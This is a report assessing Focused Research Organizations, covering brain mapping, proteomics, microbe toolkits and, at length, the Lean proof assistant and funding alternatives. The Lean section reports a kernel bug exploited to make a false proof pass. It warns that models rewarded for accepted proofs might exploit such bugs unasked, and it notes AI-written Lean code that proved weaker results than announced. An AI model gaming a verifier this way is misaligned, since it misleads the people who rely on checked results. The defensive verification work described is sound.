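Convergent Research's *Parallel Squared Technology Institute* describes the aim as studying thousands of individual cells in parallel, and 27 is still far short of that. In October 2025 three PTI scientists calculated that tags roughly the size of those now on sale could distinguish hundreds of samples, and concluded that a thousand or more might require larger molecules. This is a design study, and chemists still have to make the tags and show that they work.

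The robot that isolates single neurons can now keep up with PTI's mass spectrometers, but according to McCarty, it will become the next bottleneck if measuring speed rises by orders of magnitude. PTI's donors were also promised single-cell measurements at a hundredth of the usual cost. Cost falls more slowly than speed rises, because preparing each cell takes the same labour and chemicals however many cells are measured in the same run.

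McCarty suggests that another hundredfold improvement might let scientists profile every cell in a human brain within a few years, which seems far too optimistic for any ordinary laboratory. A hundred times PTI's current rate would be about 50,000 cells a day. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, so one machine would need about 5,500 years, and finishing in five years would take more than a thousand machines. PTI's more realistic aim is to measure every type of cell in the brain at each stage of Alzheimer's.

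The institute's scientists and their collaborators used its methods to study human brain tissue and found 281 proteins whose amounts differed in people with Alzheimer's. The patients had less of the proteasome, the machinery that breaks down unwanted proteins, which could help explain why proteins build up. The study compared tissue after death, so it can't show whether the shortage helps cause the disease or results from it.

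In October 2026 the team published a method that cuts each sample's proteins with several enzymes instead of one, producing overlapping pieces that reveal more of each protein. The method identified about 270,000 different peptides per sample, more than twice as many as comparable methods, and detected changes in Parkinson's disease that a single enzyme would have missed. Researchers will often want both the extra detail this method gets from each sample and the larger number of samples that tags and timePlex allow.

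JMod is open source, and Marblestone and Gamick report that PTI works with academic groups and contract research organizations. Contract research organizations run experiments for paying clients, so they have good reason to drop unreliable methods. Regular paid use by one of them would be better evidence of demand than another joint paper.

### Cultivarium: genetic tools for neglected microbes

Biologists do much of their genetic engineering in a few familiar microbes, such as the bacterium *E. coli*. Working with a different species can take much longer. Cultivarium's chief executive, Henry Lee, took up a new microbe as a postdoctoral researcher, and Cultivarium says the project lasted six years, longer than he expected.

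The first problem is often getting the microbe to accept and keep new DNA. Scientists usually deliver the DNA in a plasmid, a small ring that the cell copies along with its own genes. A plasmid needs an origin of replication, where copying starts, and a marker, such as an antibiotic resistance gene, that lets scientists kill the cells that did not take up the plasmid. An origin that works in one species may fail in another, so laboratories have traditionally had to try one plasmid after another until something works.

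Cultivarium's POSSUM kit tests many plasmid parts together. *Design and construction towards a pan-microbial toolkit* describes a set of 29 origins and 23 markers, which can form 667 pairs. According to Cultivarium (2025), a scientist delivers a library of plasmids to one sample of the microbe and uses DNA sequencing to identify the ones that work. In one screen, Cultivarium's scientists transferred plasmids from another bacterium into three species for which nobody had reported such a transfer, and found additional working origins for four other species.

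A newer kit, JERBOA, helps scientists find out what a microbe's genes do. It uses transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into the genome at roughly random places. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. Scientists can grow a large mixed population of these mutants and see which ones disappear, to learn what genes the microbe needs under those conditions. Addgene's *Cultivarium JERBOA Toolkit* supplies the plasmids and cites a December 2025 preprint that describes the system.

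Cultivarium's *Tools for life scientists* also lists free software, including GenomeSPOT, which uses the composition of a microbe's proteins to predict the conditions it needs to grow. This is useful because scientists can't test plasmids in a microbe they can't grow.

Convergent Research says Cultivarium aims to make it possible to engineer unfamiliar microbes in weeks rather than years. The kits plausibly save that much time when one of the plasmids works. But seven species are a small sample, and nothing in the library may work in some microbes. A good test would be to try the kits on 100 species chosen at random from a large collection and publish the failures as well as the successes. ATCC, a nonprofit that stores and sells microbes, could be a partner for this, since it is already working with Cultivarium to make more species available.

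### Drug effects, ocean carbon and two other projects

EvE Bio is building a dataset that shows which drugs act on which human proteins. A drug often affects proteins besides its intended target, which may cause side effects or make the drug useful for another disease. Existing information is patchy because scientists tend to test the drug-protein pairs that interest them, use different methods, and publish negative results less often. A systematic dataset contains comparable test results for every drug against every protein.

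The pairs that show no effect are also valuable, because they can save other laboratories from repeating a test and because researchers need them to train machine-learning models to learn what keeps a drug from affecting a protein. The dataset should need little maintenance after EvE closes. Its main weakness is that a laboratory test can't show how much of the drug reaches the protein in a patient, so each promising result needs further study. The best measure of EvE's contribution would be the number of previously unknown effects that other laboratories confirm.

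\[C\]Worthy works on measuring how much extra carbon dioxide the sea absorbs when alkaline substances are added to it. Some companies want to use this method to remove the gas from the air, since the substances change the water's chemistry so that it can absorb more. But the absorption can take months or years, and in that time currents spread the treated water over a huge area. The change in any one place soon becomes too small to distinguish from natural variation, so nobody can measure the total absorbed directly.

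Scientists can get around this with a computer model. They simulate the same stretch of ocean with and without the added material, and the difference in carbon uptake is the estimated removal. Companies that sell carbon credits need such an estimate, and so do buyers who want to check that they are getting what they paid for. A shared public model makes it harder for each seller to choose whichever method gives the largest estimate.

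The partnership with CarbonPlan helps \[C\]Worthy's models reach people who are not ocean modellers, but it does not make the models more accurate. Field trials can check their predictions of how quickly the treated water spreads and changes, but the final carbon estimate will still depend partly on simulation. An error in a model that everyone uses would affect every credit based on it, so independent models remain important.

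Imprint, an immunology project, is trying to read the record that past infections leave in the immune system. Dragonfly, an astronomy project, builds telescopes from large arrays of lenses to photograph very faint objects.

### A working tool, a used tool and a changed field

E11 and PTI have both validated their tools against older methods on similar samples, and Cultivarium has shown that its plasmids work in particular species. These are solid technical results for young organizations, but so far the developers have run most of the tests themselves, with expert staff and samples they chose. The evidence would be stronger if an independent laboratory got similar results by following the published instructions.

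Showing that others use a tool takes different evidence. Depositing plasmids with Addgene or publishing code makes outside use possible, but people can download a program without ever running it. Plasmid orders are a somewhat better measure. Papers by scientists unconnected with the FRO are better still, especially if the same laboratory uses the tool in a second study. Cultivarium's work with ATCC and PTI's with contract research organizations suggest that outsiders see some value in the tools, but neither partnership shows how many experiments depend on them.

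The number of experiments matters because a tool this expensive needs heavy use to justify its cost. E11 gave no count of outside experiments when it released PRISM, which is reasonable for a method that had only just become available, but it would be a bad sign if there were still no count by 2028.

The most ambitious claim would be that a tool has changed its field. Marblestone and Gamick define true success as a "scaled revolution", comparable to what cheap DNA sequencing did for biology. E11 would achieve this if neuroscientists routinely compared the wiring of whole mouse brains, and PTI would if researchers routinely measured proteins in thousands of single cells. Neither has happened yet, but it would be unfair to expect that so soon, since sequencing took about two decades to become as cheap as it is now.

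If either field changes, it will still be hard to tell how much an FRO contributed. Brain mapping and protein analysis are advancing quickly elsewhere, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without E11 or PTI. Marblestone and Gamick's example of a tool spreading through a field comes from mathematics, where many researchers have adopted the proof-checking language Lean.

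## The Lean project: software for checking mathematical proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The Lean FRO, which started in July 2023, took over a program that already worked and had thousands of users, whereas E11 Bio and Parallel Squared had to invent their methods. By the end of 2026, AI companies were using Lean to check proofs of some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

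### What a proof assistant does

An ordinary published proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, and mistakes can hide in the gaps. An author using Lean has to state the theorem in a formal language and give a proof with no gaps. Here is a very short one:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The second line proves it by calling omega, a tool for simple facts about whole numbers, which works out the individual steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic. If the plus signs were minus signs, the statement would be false, so omega would fail and the kernel should reject any other attempted proof.

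Lean's kernel checks each proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. The rest of Lean is much larger and may contain mistakes, but a mistake in a tool like omega should only produce steps that the kernel rejects.

### Lean before the FRO

De Moura created Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft Research. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that for several years only one other person, a student called Sebastian Ullrich, added code to it. In 2017 Lean's users started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions, theorems and proofs, and by August 2021 they had made more than 10,000 contributions to it. A new proof can use any result in Mathlib, so each addition can save later authors work.

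In 2021 volunteers also checked a complicated new proof at the request of the mathematician Peter Scholze. That autumn the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean. A week later Convergent asked de Moura and Ullrich if they would like to turn Lean into a new kind of nonprofit.

They founded the FRO almost two years later. In the same month, volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4, a new version of the language that had been in development since 2018. The FRO therefore began with a redesigned language, a large library and a chat forum with more than 5,000 members.

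Lean lacked staff. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that Lean had been a research project, in which he and Ullrich wrote papers, but that its growing community had begun to expect a better product. He said of the project's funding, "Without this money, it would be impossible to run."

### What the FRO added

The FRO has not published a total budget, but some donations to it are public. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, half to the FRO and half to a new body that supports Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). The FRO's half pays for a team of five for three years, or about $333,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 19 people counted in *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2025) would cost about $6.3 million a year. Five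 years at that size would cost a little over $30 million, within the standard range for an FRO.

Most of the work is maintenance and engineering that would not make a strong research paper. The team has written a new compiler, a reference manual and clearer error messages, and it releases a new version of Lean about once a month. Its engineers cut the memory needed to open all of Mathlib from 6 gigabytes to 3. De Moura listed six releases that each reduced the computing work needed to build the library. Together they reduced it by about 21%, or about 14% without one change by an outside contributor, Jovan Gerbscheid.

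| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11 hired in the first year | 19 in December 2025 |
| Changes merged into Lean since the FRO began | 1,545 after one year | over 7,000 by December 2025 |
| New installs of Lean's main editing software | about 30,000 in all of 2024 | about 17,000 in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Size of Mathlib | 2.0 million lines in December 2025 | 2.5 million lines in October 2026 |

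Installs overstate regular use, since many people try a program only once. Monthly active users are a better measure, and the Lean FRO's review of its first year reports that they rose 49%, though it does not give their number. In the review, the team also acknowledged that it had been slow to help new users, had not finished the manual, and could not reliably calculate one of its five measures of success.

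Some later work took longer than planned. In its road map for the year to July 2026, the Lean FRO promised a release candidate of its standard library, a code formatter and several compiler improvements. All three appear again in its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, and the team now expects to start building some of the compiler improvements in early 2027. The new plan gives much more space to independent checking of proofs and to tools for AI agents. It covers six months instead of a year because the field is changing quickly. This looks like the flexible planning that Convergent recommends, and here outsiders can see what was delayed because the team publishes its plans.

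### Proofs written by AI

Language models can write arguments that look right but contain a mistake, and people may miss it if the writing is confident. Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, however well the author explains it. Companies can also have a model attempt many proofs and train it on the ones that Lean accepts. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes two Amazon executives who credit this kind of training with helping models make fewer errors.

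Google DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, the start-up Harmonic reached gold-medal standard with Lean. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached gold-medal standard that year, but with models that reasoned in ordinary language, so AI can get good at mathematics without a proof assistant. Proof assistants became more necessary when models began to produce research faster than mathematicians could read it.

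In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. On 18 October its model found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how strongly waves can focus and for how long. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI soon published both. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in every dimension.

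In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic version of the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. The proofs show that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. Both came with Lean versions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's has 324 files and about 73,000 lines.

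A Lean version of a proof is most useful when people have real doubts about the result. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Avigad and his colleagues found the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that the solution was correct.

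They see much less value in the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic's Claude wrote in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody seriously doubted that theorem, and the code, over five times the size of Mathlib, is hard for anyone else to build on. A team that had spent months checking results about packing spheres received a complete AI-written version from a company and found that cleaning it up was more work than starting again. Mathlib is useful because people have organized it for reuse, and a proof can pass the kernel without being organized that way.

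### Bugs in the checker

Someone may be able to get a bad proof past Lean's kernel by exploiting a bug in it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug. The FRO's team pushed a fix within an hour, according to de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

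Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several kernels written by different programmers, because these are unlikely to share a bug. This was less help than hoped, because an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug but had a different one, and Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both (Lean, 2026).

Joachim Breitner, an engineer at the FRO, wanted a checker with a proof of its correctness. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, and proved it correct under his close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that the version of set theory it relies on is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. It could still give a wrong result if the software that runs it has a bug, so Breitner also made a version in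 another programming language.

In November a mathematician named Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and other mathematicians checked it with con-leche (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner had not seen an AI model exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. But rewarding a model for getting proofs accepted would encourage it to do so unasked, so it is worth finding these bugs first.

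### How much is due to the FRO?

The strongest argument for the FRO is that it paid for upkeep nobody else was funding. More mathematicians will volunteer to add their favourite theorems to a library than to rewrite a compiler or be available to handle kernel bug reports.

Companies that relied on Lean were also slow to pay for it, as one would expect with a public good. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean the backbone of the company's mission. Harmonic launched in 2024 and made this first gift in February 2026. The money would pay for slightly less than one engineer for a year. Amazon gave the FRO its largest donation in July 2026, three years after the FRO began.

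However, most of what attracts people to Lean predates the FRO or came from outside it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for using Lean. The community was also growing well before 2023. According to the Lean FRO's own history, the chat forum took 45 months to reach 5,000 members and another 34 to reach 10,000, and the FRO existed for only the last 14 of those 34 months. Growth was steady, with no obvious jump when the FRO arrived. AlphaProof's success came a year after the FRO opened, so it must have relied heavily on earlier work.

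Other funders might also have paid for Lean's development. Microsoft employed de Moura during Lean's early years, Amazon employs him now, and Hoskinson gave $20 million for the centre at Carnegie Mellon before Convergent got in touch. By 2026 the leading AI companies had strong reasons to keep a proof checker working and plenty of money to do it. If Lean had stagnated, they could have maintained their own versions or improved an older proof assistant such as Coq or Isabelle.

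Without the FRO, Lean would probably still exist and AI companies would probably still use it. But it might have improved more slowly, or split into company versions that couldn't easily share a library. Amazon argues for keeping Lean in an independent nonprofit because customers and regulators find it easier to trust a proof when they can inspect the tools behind it. The FRO's main contributions seem to be speed, reliability and neutral ownership. These were especially valuable in 2026, when AI-written proofs and kernel bugs appeared at the same time and the FRO had a paid team to deal with both.

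Even then, some of the benefit was unplanned. That year's road map did not mention a verified kernel. Breitner started the work that led to con-leche while on leave before the birth of his first child, and he writes that having no particular assignment encouraged him to try more experimental ideas. The FRO deserves some credit for employing an expert on the kernel, but this success owes more to giving a good engineer freedom than to setting milestones.

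Lean is good evidence that a full-time team can turn a research program into a dependable product, but much weaker evidence that an FRO can create an important tool from nothing, as E11 and Parallel Squared are trying to do. Marblestone and Gamick recount that Convergent chose Lean mainly as a way for mathematicians to trust one another's proofs. The choice was good, but Lean's importance for AI became clear later, so the size of its success was partly luck.

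### Proving things about software

Programmers can also use Lean to prove facts about software. A test runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Its engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. According to Lean's website, they then run the model and the real program on the same inputs to test whether the two agree, because the proofs cover only the model. Microsoft uses Lean to verify some of its cryptographic code.

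Formally verifying most software used to be too expensive because it took experts years, but AI is changing that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. An Amazon scientist used a language model with Lean to verify how one of the company's databases repairs itself, and the verification took a fraction of the time it would have taken by hand. Some people now hope to use proofs to keep AI agents within set limits.

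### When the specification is wrong

A checked proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal description of what it should do. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in which no item is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice, but a similar one in a specification for banking software or an AI agent would be much harder to find.

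Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, told Computer Weekly that the failures he finds scariest come from gaps in an agent's policy that permit something its designers never intended. He overstated what formal verification can do when he said it eliminates this risk. Lean can prove that an agent obeys its policy, or that the policy has some further property, such as never giving a customer access to another customer's data. But somebody has to think of that property and state it correctly, so a policy can still have gaps that nobody thought to check for.

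Mathematics has the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless statement of the theorem allows a, b and c all to be zero, which satisfies the equation. Lean accepts this false statement as meaningful, but would reject any proof of it. An error that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

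An expert can spot the zero at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Tau Ceti, an AI-written library run by the FRO, contains a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many journal articles. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. People choose the library's goals, but AI agents write the proofs and AI reviewers decide what goes in.

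The Lean code may also prove something different from the paper it accompanies. The post found that the code for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean did not include the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The Lean version proves a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic disproved the same hypothesis and had AI models compare its Lean version with the paper.

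Lean's developers can automate part of the solution. Their program Comparator takes a statement that people have approved and checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement without adding assumptions. A new registry called Palomar records the exact statement of each verified result along with reviewers' comments. Both tools reduce what people have to read from a whole proof to the statement and its definitions, but somebody still has to read and understand those.

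### After 2028

Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes a five-year mission, and de Moura has said that the organization must support itself by August 2028. It will then disband and become the Lean Foundation, modelled on the foundations for the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language. This is the permanent ".org", one of the outcomes Convergent offers its FROs.

Funding the foundation may be harder than setting it up. At the current budget of about $6.3 million a year, it would need 21 gifts the size of Harmonic's every year. Amazon has promised long-term support, and its donation is the FRO's largest, so it must be more than $5 million. But Amazon also employs Lean's chief architect, and if it became the foundation's main funder, users might reasonably wonder whether its needs would come before those of mathematicians. It would be better to have several large donors,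 none with control of the board.

The foundation could be smaller than the FRO. De Moura has promised that 2026 will be the last year of major changes to the language, which should make Lean easier to maintain. AI also does some of the work that engineers used to do, as it did with con-leche.

Lean may be an exception to Marblestone's rule that maintaining a tool takes far fewer people than building it, because AI companies and mathematicians keep asking for more from Lean. One AI-era project already has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The current method for checking proofs with independent kernels can't handle libraries that large. AI models are also getting better at finding bugs in the kernel, so developers have to be ready to fix them quickly. Three or four programmers could probably have maintained Lean in 2023,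 but they would have struggled in the summer of 2026.

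## Other ways to build the same tools, and the case against this one

Lean grew for ten years before it had an FRO. Other research tools have come from start-ups, contract research firms and endowed institutes, so a donor with $30 million has several alternatives to an FRO.

| | Who sets the goal | Who owns the product | How long the money lasts | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRO | Founders, parent organization and donors, before the work starts | The nonprofit, with free research use for academics | Three to seven years | The team closes and the staff lose their jobs |
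| Start-up | Founders and investors, guided by customers | The company | Until the next investment, or indefinitely if it makes a profit | It closes or changes product, and users may lose the tool |
| Contract research firm | The founder, within what clients will pay for | The firm or the client, depending on the contract | One contract at a time | Other contracts may keep the firm going |
| Endowed institute | The director or individual scientists | Usually the institute | Indefinitely, though a scientist's own term may end | The scientists move to another problem |
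| University engineering team | Professors and the agencies that fund them | Usually the university | The length of the grant | Professors stay, but engineers may have to leave |

### Ordinary companies

In an acknowledged joke, *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* (Wagen, 2023) presents the start-up as a new kind of scientific institution. It would raise about $10 million from investors, hire experienced scientists and engineers instead of trainees, and start with one modest product. The need to make a profit would stop it from doing useless research.

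Wagen thinks that start-ups could profitably do much of the research that academic laboratories do now. He accepts that some basic research is a public good and hard to make money from in a reasonable time, but he thinks most research today is not that basic. He suspects that profit is "the least bad incentive" for applied research, because a company has to make something that customers will pay for, while an academic can do well by impressing other academics. He still wants start-ups to work alongside FROs and universities, not replace them.

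The earlier break-even example supports this argument. In it, a tool costs $30 million to build and saves $20,000 on each of 1,000 experiments a year. A company that charged $10,000 per experiment would take in $10 million a year and recover the development cost in three years, not counting running costs. Its customers would keep half the saving. The figures that seem to justify a donation could therefore justify an investment. To make the case for an FRO, its founders also have to explain why a company couldn't collect enough of the benefit.

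Sometimes they can, either because the tool is a public good or because it is worth more when everybody uses the same one. A policy proposal on emerging technology from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs declined because companies made profit their main goal and left little room for research that benefits everyone.

Wagen's argument is strongest against Parallel Squared, because companies already sell chemical tags for protein analysis and might pay to develop better ones. It is weaker against \[C\]Worthy, because buyers of carbon credits have good reason to distrust a model owned by a seller.

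### Firms that live on contracts

Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research laboratories, proposes a cheaper way to start. His essay *A Scrappy Complement to FROs* (Good Science Project, 2024) takes as its model Bolt, Beranek & Newman (BBN), the firm that built the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet.

Two MIT professors founded BBN in the 1940s to do acoustics work that was too involved for their own laboratories. In the late 1950s the firm hired J.C.R. Licklider, who gave up a tenured post at MIT to join. He wanted to build computers that responded to their users immediately, at a time when most machines ran jobs in batches. He persuaded BBN to buy a computer for $150,000, about $1.5 million in today's money, and then went to Washington with one of the firm's founders to find government contracts that would use it.

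Licklider looked for contracts that would pay for parts of his plan. A study of the future of libraries, funded indirectly by the Ford Foundation, let his group work on file systems and question-answering programs. A contract for a hospital computer system brought in about $10 million in today's money over three years. The engineers had to reduce the error rate, install terminals and train doctors, which few university laboratories would have wanted to do. BBN had been solving similar problems for years when it won the ARPAnet contract in the late 1960s, and it delivered the first four nodes within a year.

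Gilliam argues that a founder with a good plan may never find a donor willing to give $20 million or more, whereas a contract firm can often start with a tenth of an FRO's money, and some need no outside funding. Gilliam cites Amodo Design, which ARIA chose as a partner in the same group as Convergent. Each contract also shows that somebody wants the next piece of work. The firm can stay open after it finishes a tool and maintain it for as long as someone pays.

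Gilliam admits that the model has risks. A firm may run out of contracts within a year, or take whatever work pays best and lose sight of its founder's plan. He advises anyone who can raise the money for an FRO to start one instead. FRO supporters could add that clients usually pay for what they already know they want. Parallel Squared's screen of 576 compounds, for example, would have been hard to sell before anybody knew it would produce a better tag.

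The choice may therefore depend on whether the founder can divide the work into pieces that are useful on their own. Gilliam borrows an example from Marblestone, who suggested that an FRO might build a new kind of microchip for neuroscience. An FRO is a good fit if one complex chip would serve many laboratories, but if the laboratories need many simpler chips, a contract firm could sell them one at a time.

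BBN is a famous success, and Gilliam does not estimate how many firms with similar ambitions became ordinary contractors. His evidence shows that the model can work, but not how often it does.

### Private laboratories and endowed institutes

Rodriques helped to invent the FRO but went on to co-found a different kind of organization, FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI agents to do scientific research. In his interview with the Federation of American Scientists, he said that his survey of private laboratories had found that they vary widely in size, and that some work towards milestones while others explore more freely. He described FROs as one type in a "menagerie".

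Rodriques concludes that an organization's mission should determine its form. If a mission needs three separate projects instead of one, its founders should run three. This is a problem for anyone who funds only FROs, because scientists who need money will describe their problem as one that a single team can solve in five years, whether or not that is the best way to solve it. But a standard form also makes it easier for a parent organization to apply what it learns from one FRO to the next.

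Endowed institutes give scientists more freedom than FROs do. According to the Wikipedia article *Arc Institute*, each of the institute's core investigators gets full funding for eight years and a laboratory of up to 20 people. A laboratory of 20 would do 160 person-years of work in that time, compared with 100 for an FRO that employs 20 people for five years. An institute can therefore match an FRO in size, and its scientists can abandon a bad idea without losing their jobs. The institute can also maintain a tool after the people who built it have moved on.

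Marblestone and Gamick agree that institutes have produced many crucial tools, but they argue that even a rich institute is not well placed to assemble a team of scientists and engineers quickly when somebody notices a new gap. Institutes can also drift from their original purpose. In Asimov Press' *Why Do Research Institutes Often Look the Same?*, Sam Arbesman argues that staff bring academic habits that gradually make a new institute more like a university, while investors push laboratories that depend on venture capital towards other familiar forms.

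An FRO's closing date is meant to prevent such drift. Still, a permanent institute can build a specific product if its leaders insist on it, as the Allen Institute did with its mouse brain atlas. An institute seems better when nobody yet knows which tool a field needs, or when the tool will need decades of upkeep. An FRO has a clearer advantage when it is obvious which tool the field needs and no existing institute wants to build it.

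### University teams with professional engineers

Gilliam's other example is the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which built self-driving vehicles for DARPA in the 1980s. The institute created posts in which engineers and project managers could earn tenure, as professors do. Chuck Thorpe, who managed some of the projects, recalled Raj Reddy telling him that his papers and awards did not matter, but "That vehicle has to move down the road."

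Doctoral students still needed theses, so the managers gave each of them one component to improve. If a component was very risky, the managers could assign several students to it, hoping one would succeed. In 1988 a student used a neural network to steer the vehicle. Seven years later, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.5% of the way.

Carnegie Mellon's example seriously challenges the claim that universities can't do such work, because it kept its students and professors but changed what it rewarded. Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* also asks the US government to support team science at universities.

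Ben Reinhardt, who helped start the research nonprofit Speculative Technologies, explains why it is hard to coordinate a project across several university laboratories. His group wanted to turn carbon dioxide and methane from the air into useful chemicals, which required about five projects with different specialists and expensive equipment. The group had to negotiate with five professors, each of whom would probably give the work at most a fifth of their attention, and then with several offices at each university. The professors might need most of a year to find students. Each university would own what its laboratory invented, so anyone who wanted to use the whole system would need several licences. Reinhardt's group has not managed to build the technology.

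His account is good evidence that coordinating several universities is difficult, but Carnegie Mellon had its team in one place. A better reply is that few universities offer such posts, and starting a new organization may be quicker than persuading a university to change its promotion rules. Nobody seems to have tested this by offering a university a full FRO budget on condition that it give engineers secure careers and let one manager run the project. If several good universities accepted, many problems that now seem to need an FRO would not need one.

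### A dozen cases and no comparison group

Gilliam and Reinhardt chose their own examples, and the evidence for FROs has the same weakness. There are only about a dozen cases, and most are unfinished. The people who promote the model also chose the problems, helped oversee the teams and supplied many of the accounts of the teams' achievements. Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that outside experts had extensively reviewed all of Convergent's FROs. Their review is a useful check on the plans, but it can't show what would have happened without the money.

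FAS's *Estimating the U.S. Government’s Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* makes the same distinction for public research as a whole. Showing that an investment produced something valuable does not show that the investment was needed to produce it.

Even the list of cases is incomplete. In 2023 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, named Rejuvenome as one of four existing FROs. It was set up to test possible anti-ageing treatments on a large scale. Marblestone did not mention it when the Federation asked him in 2025 about the biggest successes. The omission doesn't mean Rejuvenome failed, but a fair evaluation would need to find out what happened to every FRO, including those outside Convergent.

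José Luis Ricón, who designed one of the first FROs, asked people behind several new science institutions whether research on science funding had shaped their plans. In *Evidence and the design and reform of scientific institutions* (Nintil, February 2022), he reports that it mostly had not. They had relied on their own experience and conversations with scientists, and used the research mainly to support conclusions they had already reached.

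Ricón doubts that experiments would settle such questions, because researchers disagree about how to measure good science, samples are small, and an applicant who loses one grant may win another. Measurement is a less serious problem for FROs, because each promises a particular tool. An evaluator can check whether the tool exists, how well it works and who uses it without measuring the quality of science in general.

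Comparisons are also common for ordinary research programmes. UKRI's *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for Britain's main public research funder, identified more than 140 studies and focused on methods that estimate what would have happened without the funding. *Evaluating Scientific Impact* (Brewe, 2025) describes a small example from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which follows 16 physicists who won grants in 2022 and eight who seemed equally promising but did not. It compares how often other scientists cite the two groups' papers, after adjusting for citation habits in each subfield.

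### How to find out whether FROs work

An evaluation of FROs could also follow the projects that narrowly missed funding. It would need a measure other than citations, because a rejected FRO may never exist, whereas a physicist whose proposal is rejected usually still has a laboratory. The evaluator should therefore track later progress on the problem the FRO meant to solve, rather than the founder's later work.

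1. Before the final decision, the selection panel lists all the proposals it would be happy to fund. For each one, it records the missing tool, a test that would show the gap has closed, and a forecast of who would close it without an FRO.
2. If there is not enough money for all of them, the funder chooses from the list by lottery. If donors won't accept a lottery, the panel publishes its scores so that evaluators can compare proposals just above and below the cut-off.
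3. After two, five and ten years, people with no stake in the funder look for a tool that passes each test, whoever built it. They record what it cost, how many outside laboratories use it and on what terms.
4. The funder publishes the results for every proposal on the list, including FROs that closed early.

The evaluation is meant to detect cases where a university or company builds a rejected team's tool, so these cases do not spoil the comparison. Support from another funder of FROs would be more of a problem, because the rejected group would then contain FROs too. The evaluators would have to count those projects separately.

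A natural starting point would be the three teams from the British residency that were not among the two launches ARIA announced. Three projects are too few to prove anything, but following them would take little effort and would show whether the method is practical.

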